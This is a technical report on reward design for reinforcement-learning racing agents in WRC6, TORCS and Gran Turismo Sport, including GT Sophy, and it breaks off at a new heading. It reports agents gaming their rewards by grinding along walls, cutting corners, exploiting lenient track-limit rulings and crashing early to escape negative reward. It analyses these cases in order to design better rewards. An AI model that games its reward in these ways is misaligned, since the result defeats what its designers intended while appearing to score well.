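Wang and colleagues ended an episode when the car left the track or faced the opposite way. They found that the car often slid after a corner and finished pointing backwards, which ended the episode. With training it learned to lift off the accelerator before corners. The reward has no term for braking, so the agent must have learned this from the reward it lost by sliding, a large part of which was lost because the episode ended early.

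The rule didn't always work. Sometimes the car ran off the track and got stuck without TORCS detecting it, and the episode continued for up to 60,000 steps with the car stationary. The agent learned from a memory of its last 100,000 steps, so one such episode could fill 60% of that memory. Wang and colleagues ended these episodes by hand when they noticed them.

In Bári's settings, most of the deterrent comes from ending the episode. The agent loses 10 points, and the episode ends, if the car leaves the track, turns back, suffers any damage, moves backwards, or has a negative total reward after 500 steps. Finishing the lap earns 100 points. The main reward is the distance gained in each step, with 20 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.995. A car doing 40 m/s gains 2 m a step, so if it keeps up that speed, its discounted future reward is about 400 points. Ending the episode takes all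 of that away, which is about 40 times the explicit penalty.

These numbers also keep the agent from learning to stay parked, because even bad driving gets a higher reward. Ignoring a small penalty on extreme control outputs, a car that never moves loses at most 10 points after 25 seconds, or 0.8 after discounting. A beginner that drives 60 m in three seconds and then flies off the track gets about 45.

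Bári counts a car as off the track only when p exceeds 1.2, so on a track 12 m wide the middle of the car can go 1.2 m over the edge. An agent could cut corners by that much without being penalized.

The size of the final penalty matters much more when the rewards ahead are negative. If a car unavoidably loses c points at every step, staying on the road is worth −c/(1 − γ), which is −100 when c = 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent then does better by taking a penalty of 10 and ending the episode, so it learns to crash as early as possible. To prevent this, the designer has to make the final penalty greater than c/(1 − γ) or keep the running reward from going negative.

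Some of the rewards above can go negative. Under c|p|, a car stuck at a standstill halfway between the middle and the edge loses 0.5 a step at c = 1, worth −50 over an endless run, so driving off the track is an improvement if ending an episode has no penalty. With the distance penalty in WRC6, a car more than 1 m from the middle (with d in metres) earns less the faster it goes. It can always get back to 0 by stopping, which also ends its run. In both cases, a well-trained agent would steer back to the middle and earn a positive reward, so the danger is early in training, before the agent has learned how. The smooth version of the WRC6 reward avoids the problem, because a car pointing along the road always earns something above 0.

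If v is negative in reverse, the formula v(cos α − d) gives a positive reward whenever d is greater than 1, because both factors are negative. A car facing straight along the road and reversing at 5 m/s, 3 m from the middle, would earn 10. Jaritz and colleagues ended a run when the car went the wrong way or made no progress, which prevents this.

Ending episodes early lengthens training. Bári's agent always met the corners in order, and any corner it hadn't mastered ended the run. It spent about 4 million steps, or 56 hours of driving, learning to brake for a single hairpin a fifth of the way round. It needed about 10 million steps to complete its first lap and about a billion to reach the pace of a professional. Jaritz and colleagues reduced the extra training time by restarting the car at random checkpoints. Compared with always starting at the beginning, this increased the share of the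 track the cars explored by 32% on the snow track and 65% on the mountain track.

### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. From these they developed eight checks that a designer can make without training an agent. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning. The table applies the checks to R = v(cos α − d). The answers on shaping, crashing and staying in the middle are Knox and colleagues' own, and the rest follow from what they and Jaritz and colleagues report.

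| Check | What it asks | The WRC6 reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward tell the agent how to drive instead of measuring the result? | Yes, through the distance from the middle |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | No, it prefers a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Indifference point | At what crash rate is driving worth the same as not driving? | None, since even a certain crash is better |
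| Learnable loophole | Does it encourage a bad habit seen in training? | Yes, staying in the middle through bends |
| Missing attribute | Does it leave out something that matters? | Contact with walls and scenery |
| Redundant attribute | Does it count something twice? | Possibly the heading, if v is already speed along the road |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust it after watching the agent? | Yes, after the cars slid along the rail |
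| Incomplete description | Did the paper leave out part of the problem? | The discount factor |

The indifference point needs some arithmetic. Knox and colleagues estimate the total reward for three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Then they look for the probability of success p at which gambling on the drive is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

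G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

One reward they examine is for a car turning at a junction, a drive of about 20 m. The totals are 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put, so driving and staying put have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.835. That is about five successful turns for every crash, or one crash every 110 m. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should drive.

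Only nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison. Seven of them scored the crash higher than staying parked, so under those rewards no crash rate was too high. Under the stricter of the other two, driving broke even with staying parked at one crash per kilometre. By the paper's rough estimate, that threshold would accept a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

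They exempt the WRC6 agent from this comparison with road safety because it plays a racing game. By their figures, a successful drive of 9.87 km earns 1,065,960 points, a crash halfway earns 532,980 and a parked car earns 0.

The same method shows how large a penalty for hits could have been. A parked car earns 0, so driving scores higher than parking only if the penalty is smaller than the reward the car earns between hits. The WRC6 agent averaged 184 m between hits, so the limit, ignoring the distance term, would have been the reward for 184 m of driving. Early in training an agent hits things more often, which lowers the limit, so a penalty that suits a trained agent could keep a new one parked.

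Knox and colleagues discuss this objection to heavy collision penalties and suggest either starting with a good enough driver or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. The agent then finishes training on the reward the designer intends.

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers added rewards for how to drive. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers they examined closely, and none of the eight described a safeguard like the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one algorithm, tested for a limited time, and that the reward may fail elsewhere. They also concede that trial and error probably explains why they found no spectacular loopholes in driving papers. Designers would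 have noticed the loopholes and changed the reward, as happened with the guard rail.

To find a subtler loophole, they suggest estimating the total reward for a drive that contains the bad habit and for the same drive with only the habit removed. For racing, the estimates have to include the discount factor, which they leave out of their own. Without discounting, a clean run and a run spent scraping along the rail earn the same total under the speed reward, because both cover the same 9.87 km. Discounting gives the faster run a higher total, and in WRC6 that may well be the one on the rail.

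## Gran Turismo Sport, 2020: agents that leaned on the walls

In Gran Turismo Sport, Fuchs and colleagues saw their cars slide round bends against the wall, much as Jaritz and colleagues had in WRC6. Fuchs and colleagues attributed this to the discounting of future rewards and penalised touching the wall, whereas the WRC6 team had attributed it to the rail running parallel to the road and penalised distance from the middle of the road.

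### Eighty cars on four consoles

The game runs only on a PlayStation and only in real time, and researchers cannot pause it. Fuchs and colleagues compensated by running 20 cars on each of four PlayStation 4 consoles. They spread the cars evenly along the track so that they would seldom disturb one another, started them at 100 km/h and let them drive for 100 seconds. Each round produced about 2.2 hours of driving. In the first of three settings, the agents beat the fastest human lap after 56 to 73 hours of real time and nearly a million kilometres of driving.

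The agent was trained with soft actor-critic. One network, the actor, picks the steering angle and a combined throttle and brake signal. Other networks, the critics, estimate the discounted sum of rewards that follows each choice, and training shifts the actor towards choices with higher estimates. The "soft" part is a bonus for varied choices, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. The actor's inputs include the car's speed, its angle to the road, 13 distances to the edge of the track, the curvature of the road from 1.0 to 2.8 seconds ahead, and whether the car is touching a wall.

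The team trained a separate agent for each setting. Settings A and B both use the Central Outer Loop of the game's Tokyo Expressway, with an Audi TT Cup in A and a slower Mazda Demio in B. Setting C uses the Audi on a harder track with long straights and very tight turns.

### Why the cars did not brake

Fuchs and colleagues argue that discounting weakens the incentive to brake. In the invented bend, where braking loses 10 m at once and gains 20 m six seconds later, an agent with the Mazda's discount factor of 0.98 would count braking as a net loss of about 3 m.

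A car loses less by not braking when a wall lines the bend. On open ground, a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide and stops advancing within a second or two, soon enough for the loss to count. A wall turns the car so that it keeps advancing, and much of the loss comes several seconds later, as lower speed on the next straight.

Without a wall penalty, the trained agents ground along the walls in sharp bends instead of braking. The discounting explanation fits this behavior well. Fuchs and colleagues could have tested it directly by raising the discount factor without the penalty to see whether the grinding stopped, but they do not report such a test.

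### A fixed penalty that failed in two ways

Fuchs and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for contact failed whatever its size. The agent did not react to a weak penalty, and with a strong one it learned to brake fully and stand still to avoid risking contact.

The table shows why a usable middle value is hard to find. It lists the net reward per step for a car touching a wall, at ten steps a second and with progress in metres. The two fixed penalties are invented. The last column uses the penalty the team adopted, 0.0005 times the square of the speed in metres per second.

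| Speed along the wall | Progress per step | Net, fixed penalty of 0.5 | Net, fixed penalty of 3 | Net, speed-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.49 |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.8 |
| 50 m/s | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.75 |

A penalty of 0.5 removes only a tenth of the reward for a car scraping a wall at 50 m/s. A penalty of 3 removes more than half, but it also makes the reward negative for every contact below 30 m/s. An untrained car is often slow and often against a wall, so it can lose reward on most of its runs, while a parked car gets 0.

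A fixed penalty also encourages a car to slide along a wall faster. Over 100 m of wall, a penalty of 1.25 per step adds up to 25 at 50 m/s but 50 at 25 m/s, because the slower car is in contact for twice as long. The speed-squared penalty adds up to 25 at 50 m/s and 12.5 at 25 m/s, so a car that is going to touch the wall anyway is penalized less if it slows down first.

### The speed-squared penalty

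The reward that worked was

r = progress − c_w‖v‖² while the car touches a wall, and r = progress otherwise

where v is the car's velocity and c_w is the penalty weight, 0.0005 in all three settings. Fuchs and colleagues justify the square physically. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and the more energy a car has when it hits a wall, the more it loses. They credit earlier work on collision avoidance with a similar penalty.

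The formula uses the car's whole speed, not just the part directed into the wall. A car that meets a wall at 5 degrees has less than 1% of its kinetic energy directed into the wall, so a penalty on that part alone would hardly affect grinding. With the whole speed, a gentle scrape at 50 m/s is penalized as heavily per step as a head-on crash at 50 m/s. This is crude as physics, but it suits the aim of stopping grinding.

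At 50 m/s, the penalty is 0.0005 × 2,500 = 1.25 per step, while the car earns 5 for progress. The car therefore keeps three quarters of its reward. The penalty would cancel the progress reward only at 200 m/s (720 km/h), far faster than any car in these tests goes.

A penalty can still be enough, because it only has to outweigh the advantage that discounting gives to not braking. In the invented bend, that advantage was about 3 m. Suppose the car that doesn't brake reaches the wall after a second and leans on it for another second at 40 m/s. The penalty is 0.8 per step, or about 6 in total after discounting, so braking becomes the better choice. If the contact lasts only half a second, the penalty is about 3 and the two choices are roughly equal. With these numbers, the penalty would stop long contact but leave short touches worthwhile.

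### If the speed is in km/h

These figures assume that speed is in metres per second, but Fuchs and colleagues do not give the unit in their formula. They give the top speed as 270 km/h when describing the agent's inputs, and Wurman and colleagues use km/h in the wall penalty for GT Sophy, which Fuchs also worked on. If the formula uses km/h, the penalty for contact at 50 m/s (180 km/h) would be 16.2 per step, more than three times the progress reward.

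The other hint is that *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula in the same game with weights ten and twenty times as large. The next table shows what each weight would mean in either unit.

| Penalty weight | Speed above which contact is a net loss, if v is in m/s | The same, if v is in km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
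| 0.0005 (Fuchs and colleagues) | 720 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 0.005 (Song and colleagues) | 72 km/h | 5.6 km/h |
| 0.01 (Song and colleagues, final stage) | 36 km/h | 2.8 km/h |

If speed was in km/h, the heaviest weight would make wall contact at walking pace a net loss, and a tenth of a second against a wall at 180 km/h would cancel 324 m of progress. That seems extreme for an agent that still touched walls after training, so metres per second looks slightly more likely, at least for Song and colleagues. The two teams may have used different units.

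The unit of speed matters to anyone who reuses the weight. If speed is in metres per second, a weight of 0.0005 gives a mild penalty, and brief wall contact can still be worthwhile. If speed is in km/h, any contact at racing speed lowers the total reward, so even an agent with a very short horizon would have little reason to touch a wall. In both units the penalty is tiny for a slow car, which explains why the agents did not learn to avoid it by stopping.

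Fuchs and colleagues probably didn't finely tune the value. Training took days and the game could not run faster than real time, so they could not search widely over settings.

### Lap times

For comparison, Polyphony Digital supplied the personal best laps of everyone who had entered online time trials with the same cars and tracks.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
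| Agent | 1:15.913 | 1:39.408 | 2:06.701 |
| Fastest human | 1:16.062 | 1:39.445 | 2:07.319 |
| Median human | 1:22.300 | 1:47.259 | 2:13.980 |
| Game's built-in driver | 1:26.899 | 1:52.075 | 2:14.252 |
| Human participants | 52,303 | 28,083 | 52,335 |

The agent beat the fastest human by 0.15, 0.04 and 0.62 seconds in settings A, B and C. Fuchs and colleagues also limited how quickly the agent could change its steering and pedals to what a person can do with a wheel, which made little difference. In April 2020, an update to the game changed how the Audi drove, which made the human data for A and C out of date. They retrained the agent for setting A, and it lapped in 1:14.686, against 1:14.775 for the fastest of 71,005 people.

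The agents learned the racing line that the WRC6 cars had missed. A penalty on wall contact, unlike one on distance from the middle of the road, lets a car use the road's full width. The game's built-in driver keeps a safety margin from the walls, so it has to take tighter curves and exits some bends up to 50 km/h slower than the agents.

An expert player whose times in two of the settings were in the top 0.4% of the human data called the agent's driving very aggressive. He said he could drive the same path, but that in 999 of 1,000 attempts he would hit a wall, which "destroys my whole lap time". The agent's fast lap therefore runs very close to the walls without relying on them.

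### Did leaning on the wall save time?

The expert's remark suggests that wall contact is slow in Gran Turismo Sport, and that the grinding agents were losing lap time. On that reading, their habit came purely from the short horizon. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same penalty for a different reason. They say it prevents the agent from learning to save time by hitting a wall, yet they also write that an impact slows the car and pushes it off its best path.

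Both could be true, on different bends. A car that hits a wall squarely loses a lot of time, while one that leans on it gently through a long curve may lose less than it would by braking. Lap times for the wall-riding agents would help settle this, but neither team reports any. This matters because a longer horizon removes the incentive only if wall-riding is slower over the whole lap. If it is faster, an agent with a perfect lap-time reward would also do it unless it was penalised.

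Ross Chastain, who drives in the American stock car series NASCAR, showed in October 2022 that riding the wall can be faster in a real car. On the last lap at Martinsville he kept his foot down and rode the outside wall through the final two turns. He went from tenth to fifth, set the series' fastest ever lap at the track and qualified for the championship final, according to NASCAR's *Ross Chastain clinches Championship 4 berth at buzzer with video-game move* (2022). He remembered the move from a 2005 video game. He lost his brakes and broke part of the suspension, but the race was over by then, so the damage didn't affect his result. The result stood, but officials then announced that an existing safety rule covered the move and that drivers would get a lap or time penalty for it, as NBC Sports' *NASCAR outlaws Ross Chastain Martinsville move* reports. In 2024 they penalised Christopher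 Bell for riding the same wall, which dropped him from 18th to 22nd and out of the title race. Bell denied doing it on purpose, according to RACER's *Bell denies trying to wall-ride after NASCAR eliminates him from playoffs* (2024).

### Contact that came back

In the 2021 version of their paper, Fuchs and colleagues found that wall contacts returned when they changed the car, the tyre friction or the delay before the agent's commands took effect.

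The reward affects an agent only during training. Afterwards its driving is fixed, and in this case it suited one car on one track and left almost no margin, which a small change can use up. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² has to slow from 70 m/s to 50 m/s for a bend, which takes 120 m. With 10% less grip, the safe speed in the bend falls to about 47 m/s and the car needs 147 m to slow down. An agent that brakes at the usual point then reaches the bend too fast.

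In these contacts, unlike in the original grinding, the agent tries to brake but misjudges how much. A count of wall contacts would not separate the two, so a designer also has to look at the brake signal. A larger penalty would help with grinding, while training with varied cars and grip seems better suited to fixing the misjudgements.

Song and colleagues trained an agent to overtake in three stages. It drove first alone on the track, then with another car and a penalty weight of 0.005 on both wall and car contact, and finally with both weights doubled to 0.01. This resembles Knox and colleagues' advice to start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves. Song and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of ten seconds.

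In one test the agent had to pass five cars that started ahead of it. It was quicker than an expert player but collided more with the other cars and the wall. The wall collisions don't show that a longer horizon and a heavier penalty fail to prevent grinding, because an agent in traffic may also touch a wall when it has too little room or when passing gains enough to make a scrape worthwhile.

### The same penalty with a camera

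Imamura and colleagues kept the speed-squared penalty but replaced most of the exact track measurements with the picture on the screen. They collected about 630,000 screenshots while adding random disturbances to the game's built-in driver, then trained a network to estimate 27 quantities from each screenshot, including the distances to the track's edges and the curvature of the road ahead. The driving agent received the network's internal summary of each picture, along with the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, its previous steering command and the wall-contact signal.

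The agent drove the Mazda on the Tokyo track, as in setting B, so the results are comparable. It lapped in 1:42.717, which was 4.5 seconds faster than the median human and in the top 10% of about 28,000 players, but 3.3 seconds slower than the agent with exact measurements. In most corners it passed just beside the inner wall without touching it.

The pictures reached the agent about 67 milliseconds late. At typical speeds on the lap, the car covers roughly 3 m in that time, which is a lot when it is aiming for a line right beside a wall. The agent trained with this delay from the start and evidently learned to allow for it. The result also shows that the penalty doesn't depend on exact knowledge of the track's edges, although the agent still needed the game to report each contact.

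### Where there was no wall

The reward that Fuchs and colleagues used has no term for leaving the track. This hardly mattered in settings A and B, because the walls that the agents had an incentive to grind along also kept them from cutting corners.

Setting C has a hairpin where part of the border is only a painted line. According to Fuchs and colleagues, no wall stops a car that overshoots there, so drivers have to brake early to stay on the track. The agent started braking about 100 m before the bend.

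The progress reward explains why it did so without a penalty. When a car goes straight on at a hairpin, it moves away from the road while the nearest point on the centreline barely moves. The car immediately stops earning reward and has to come back before it can earn more. This loss comes within a couple of seconds, so even an agent with a horizon of 5.6 seconds accounts for it.

This protects only the outside of the bend. A car that cuts across the inside still earns progress for the road it skips, so only a wall, slow ground or the agent's failure to discover the route would stop it. In setting C, the agent's path and exit speed at the hairpin were similar to the fastest human's, so it did not cut across there.

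It is unclear why, in one short segment of setting C, the agent was about 100 faster than the fastest human, presumably in km/h. The difference was far smaller everywhere else on the lap. Fuchs and colleagues treat the segment as an outlier and cap the colour scale of their map. The two drivers may simply have braked at different points, but a shortcut could also explain the gap, and the reward would not have penalised one. GT Sophy's designers, Fuchs among them, later added an explicit penalty for going off course.

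## GT Sophy and the limits of the track

GT Sophy raced on three circuits in Gran Turismo Sport. One of them, the Circuit de la Sarthe at Le Mans, has corners that are particularly easy to cut, so the designers had to penalize the agent for leaving the track.

The resulting agent was fast. On 2 July 2021, Wurman and colleagues asked three of the world's best players to beat its lap times, each on a different circuit. The players could see a "ghost" of GT Sophy's car as they drove.

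| Circuit | Car | Player's best lap | GT Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Fast road car | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | GT3-class racing car | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Sarthe | Red Bull X2019, over 300 km/h | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

GT Sophy trained for a time trial on ten consoles, each running 20 cars. It could get around the track within hours and was faster than 95% of players within a day or two. Removing the last tenths of a second took at least nine more days, bringing the total to more than 45,000 hours of driving.

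### Who decides where the track ends

For the reward, GT Sophy's designers used the game's own rule, under which a car is off course once three or more tyres are out of bounds. They could instead have compared the car's position with the track edges in their map of each circuit, which marked the left edge, right edge and centreline as rows of points. The agent received the next six seconds of this map at every step.

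The game's off-track ruling can differ from the drawn edge of the track at a kerb. Suppose the game allows cars to use a metre-wide kerb on the inside of a bend. A reward based on the drawn edge would penalise the agent for using that metre, and it would learn a tighter, slower line than its human opponents take. A reward based on the game's ruling trains the agent under the same rule that determines penalties in a race.

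GT Sophy didn't know in advance where the legal area ended, because its map left out the kerbs and the surfaces beyond the track edges. Wurman and colleagues count this as an advantage for human players, who can see them. The agent could only learn the limits by driving there and finding out whether it got the off-course signal. It learned them well. Sony AI describes the car taking a series of left and right turns on the second half of the Seaside track, using as much of the kerb as it can with very little loss of speed.

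The drawback is that the agent also learns to use any leniency in the game's rulings, because the reward does not discourage a line that the game accepts but a real steward would not.

### Four terms for a car on its own

GT Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, four of which apply to a car driving alone. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) attributes the function to years of iterative design. The designers hand-tuned a separate set of weights for each circuit.

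In the table, k is the car's speed in km/h, and both times are measured over the tenth of a second between the previous decision and the current one.

| Term | Formula before weighting | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | Distance gained along the centreline, in metres, or 0 while off course | All circuits |
| Off-course penalty, squared | −(time off course) × k² | Seaside and Maggiore |
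| Off-course penalty, linear | −(time off course) × k, doubled in the first and last chicanes | Sarthe |
| Wall penalty | −(time touching a wall) × k² | All circuits |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −(sum over four tyres of slip ratio × slip angle) | Seaside and Maggiore |

GT Sophy used the same progress reward as Fuchs and colleagues, with masking added to reduce the incentive to cut corners. Because this reward depends on each step lasting a tenth of a second, the GT Sophy team discarded steps lengthened by network delays. Otherwise a car would sometimes have appeared to leap along the track.

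The off-course penalty is larger for a fast excursion than for a slow one over the same distance. Driving 100 m over the grass at 252 km/h takes 1.43 seconds and incurs a penalty of 90,720 times the weight. At 50 km/h, the same 100 m takes 7.2 seconds and incurs 18,000 times the weight. A car that has already left the track is therefore penalized less if it slows down and rejoins gently. The linear version doesn't have this effect because time multiplied by speed is distance, so 100 m of grass incurs 360 times the weight at any speed.

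Wurman and colleagues used the linear version of the penalty at Sarthe because cars go much faster there and the squared values would become extremely large. Large penalties also destabilized the critics, the networks that estimate future reward, because a single step could produce a huge loss. The team therefore capped how far one batch of data could change these networks.

The wall penalty has the same squared form as the 2020 one, but it depends on the time spent in contact, whereas the earlier formula counted any step with contact in full. The physics in Gran Turismo Sport runs at 60 frames a second, or six frames per decision, so if the game counts contact frame by frame, touching the wall for one frame brings a sixth of the penalty for a full step of contact.

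The tyre-slip penalty multiplies each tyre's slip ratio, capped at 1, by its slip angle and adds the results for all four tyres. The slip ratio measures how far a tyre's rolling speed differs from its speed over the ground, as when a wheel spins or locks. The slip angle is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it moves. The penalty is close to zero for a car that corners hard without spinning or locking its wheels, or one that spins its wheels in a straight line. With angles in radians, a slip ratio of 0.1 and a slip angle of 0.1 on all four tyres give a penalty of 0.04 before weighting. A slide with locked wheels at a slip angle of 0.5 gives 2.

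No racing rule forbids slipping tyres. Sony AI says the tyre-slip penalty is there to speed up learning, which makes it a reward term for how to drive, the kind Knox and colleagues warn about. Its form limits the risk because it barely affects ordinary fast cornering, and the designers left it out at Sarthe.

All these penalties are zero for a parked car, and the wall and grass penalties are tiny for a slow one. A car on the grass loses 100 times the penalty's weight per second at 10 km/h, compared with 63,504 times at 252 km/h. An untrained agent therefore has little reason to freeze, unlike the 2020 agents, which froze under a heavy fixed penalty.

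### Why masking is not enough

The invented chicane from the start of the report shows a problem the mask doesn't solve. The chicane is 120 m long on the centreline, and a car that follows the road at 30 m/s takes 4 seconds. If the other car now goes straight across the 100 m of grass at 70 m/s (252 km/h), it takes 1.43 seconds.

The mask removes all 120 m of progress that the cutting car would have earned in the chicane. But the cutting car is back on the road 2.57 seconds before the lawful car leaves the chicane, and at 70 m/s it covers 180 m in that time. After 4 seconds the lawful car has earned 120 m of progress and the cutting car 180 m, so cutting still earns 60 m more.

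The penalty has to remove at least that 60. For the squared version, the time off course times the square of the speed is 1.43 × 252² ≈ 90,720, so the break-even weight is 60/90,720, or about 0.00066. For the linear version, the time off course times the speed is 360, so the break-even weight is 60/360, or about 0.17. Both weights assume that the game reports time in seconds. Without the mask, the cutting car would be 180 ahead, and both weights would need to be three times as large.

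The answer depends on how fast the car can cross the grass.

| Speed across the grass | Lead left after masking | Break-even weight, squared | Break-even weight, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 198 km/h | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 216 km/h | 20 m | 0.00026 | 0.06 |
| 252 km/h | 60 m | 0.00066 | 0.17 |
| 300 km/h | 113 m | 0.0010 | 0.31 |

Below 198 km/h the mask is enough on its own. Above that, both weights have to rise with speed, but the squared penalty's weight levels off and never has to exceed 0.0031 for this chicane. This is because the squared penalty for crossing the same strip of grass grows in proportion to speed, and so, roughly, does the gain. The linear penalty for that strip is fixed, so the cut is always worthwhile in a fast enough car. This is a drawback of using the linear version at Sarthe, the circuit with the fastest car. It probably explains why the designers doubled the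 penalty in two chicanes there, which halves the base weight they needed.

Discounting makes the problem a little easier because the penalty comes before the extra road. At GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, the break-even weights at 252 km/h fall to about 0.00045 and 0.11. The calculation understates the cutting car's lead because it treats the cars as equally fast after the first 4 seconds, although the cutting car leaves the chicane at 70 m/s and its rival at 30 m/s. But it also ignores the grass, which would slow the cutting car down or spin it round.

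Masking could also bring back a form of back-and-forth driving that signed progress had prevented. If the mask hides distance lost as well as distance gained, a car could drive forwards on the road, return over the grass without losing reward, and then earn reward for the same stretch again. Even without a penalty, though, the return leg earns nothing, so at equal speeds the loop earns only half as much as driving on for the same time. There is no sign that GT Sophy ever did this.

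### Training without the penalty

Wurman and colleagues retrained the time-trial agent on Lago Maggiore with parts of its reward changed. They trained each version five times, varying only the random starting point, and averaged the results.

| Reward | Average lap time | Laps inside the track limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward | 114.47 s | 98% |
| Without the off-course penalty | 115.07 s | 90% |
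| Fixed cost for every step | Over 130 s | Not reported |

Without the penalty, the agent was 0.6 seconds slower and went outside the limits on five times as many laps. If laps are independent, an agent that stays within the limits on 98% of laps would go over them at least once in about 11% of six-lap runs, compared with nearly half for an agent at 90%.

Five runs is a small sample. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee objected to the original three and suggested 8 to 16. The designers increased the number to five and added bars showing the full range of results. They replied that each run tied up its equipment for more than ten days, and conceded that they could not reach the level of statistical confidence everyone would like. A finished agent's lap times on this circuit had a standard deviation of 0.061 seconds over 200 laps, so 0.6 seconds is large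 compared with its lap-to-lap variation. Differences between training runs may be larger than that variation.

Wurman and colleagues report that the agent free to cut corners was slower, but they don't explain this odd result. One likely reason is that Maggiore has few shortcuts worth taking. An agent that had found a good one would use it on nearly every lap, but 90% of the laps were legal. It seems more likely that the car sometimes ran wide and lost time. This isn't conclusive, because an average of 90% could also come from four agents that always stayed on the track and one that cut a corner on half its laps.

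The penalty may also have helped the agent learn. When a car runs wide, much of the loss comes later, as lower speed on the next straight, and the agent has to work out which earlier action caused it. A penalty arrives as soon as the third tyre crosses the line. The mask also gives some immediate signal, assuming it stayed on during the test. A car that is off course for three steps at 180 km/h misses 15 m of progress, and a squared penalty at the break-even weight of 0.00066 would take away another 6.4, making the signal about 40% stronger. The signal would still grow with the car's speed.

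At Sarthe, removing the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. Sony AI shows an agent, trained there without the off-track penalty, that cuts corners and laps faster than one that follows the rules. In a race it would have received a 28-second penalty on a lap of a little over three minutes. The game enforces the penalty by slowing the car to 100 km/h in marked zones of the track. Sony AI does not say how many agents it trained this way or whether the mask was on, so this is an illustration rather than a measured effect. It is still more direct evidence about corner-cutting than the Maggiore result, because the agent did cut corners at Sarthe and there may have been nothing to exploit at Maggiore.

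The fixed penalty per step is the reward closest to lap time. The agent loses the same amount at every step until it finishes, so the shortest lap loses least. This reward failed badly, and according to an early draft of the paper, the agent never learned to complete the track. That is unsurprising because a lap of Maggiore takes about 1,140 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.9896, anything that happens at the finish line counts for about seven millionths of its full value at the start of the lap. Over the ten seconds or so that the agent effectively looks ahead, a car at full throttle and a parked car lose the same amount, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

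The published ablations do not cover the wall penalty or the tyre-slip penalty, so it is unknown whether GT Sophy would have leaned on walls without a penalty. Its 9.6-second horizon is longer than the roughly five-second horizon of the 2020 agents, which should make wall-riding less likely, but no one has reported testing this.

### What remained

In the Sarthe race of October 2021, GT Sophy's cars still received several small penalties for exceeding the course limits, particularly in the final chicanes, as did the human drivers. The doubled penalty applied there, and GT Sophy had trained specifically on getting through the last chicane in light traffic.

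Other cars partly explain the agent's penalties. In the *Peer Review File*, the designers mention that the agent sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane and got a penalty, although it had the skill to pass later in the race. They had tried hard to discourage this, including by masking the bonus for passing in the first and last chicanes. Some of the best human players in the world also got penalties of this kind, so it may be unreasonable to expect none from cars racing that close to the limit.

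A later experiment suggests that an agent can stay within the game's limits and still drive on the grass a lot. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GT Sophy 1.0 took aggressive routes because it had learned to stay stable on simulated grass. They considered this dangerous for a real car, since real grass and tyres change from hour to hour, and tried to keep the agent on course without retraining it.

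The method adds a planner on top of the finished agent. At each step, the planner generates many slightly different sequences of steering and pedal commands, uses a learned model of the car to predict where each would lead, and scores them. A sequence scores well if the original agent would have been likely to choose it and it keeps the car on course. The planner then applies a weighted average of the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. The results are averages over 30 laps.

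| Driver | Lap time | Off-course steps per lap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.77 s | 93.1 |
| With the planner | 123.34 s | 9.0 |
| With the planner, after about 100 more laps of data | 122.93 s | 4.4 |
| Retrained with an extra reward for staying on course, 80,000 laps | 130.00 s | 0.9 |

The 93 steps off course are hard to reconcile with an agent that kept 98% of its laps inside the limits at Maggiore. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car was off course for about 9 seconds per lap. This experiment most likely defined the track limits more strictly than the game does, for example by treating kerbs and verges that the game accepts as off course, though a different circuit or version of the agent could also have contributed.

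Staying on course made laps 5.2 seconds slower with the better planner and 12.2 seconds slower with the retrained agent, which the team calls very conservative. Some of the lost time comes from giving up useful ground at the edge of the track, but some must come from the methods themselves, because the planner's driving is a compromise around an agent that had learned a different line, and the retrained agent is slower still. The figures therefore overstate how much of GT Sophy's speed came from driving on the grass.

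### Driving beside a wall

GT Sophy drives close to walls without touching them, according to Gran Turismo's *Technology* page, though in videos it can look like the wall-riding agents of 2020. The page presents "driving along the walls" as one of the agent's skills, with a clip of the car taking a series of tight curves right up against the walls.

GT Sophy's wall penalty applies only while the car is touching a wall, so it penalises wall-riding but not driving close to the wall. A car that passes a few centimetres from a wall is using the full width of the road, as a good driver would, and turning with its tyres alone. The WRC6 agents, by contrast, lost more reward the further they strayed from the middle of the road.

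The game's contact signal, read together with the brake input, is a better test for wall-riding in a trained agent than distance from the wall.

### A test driver with wider limits

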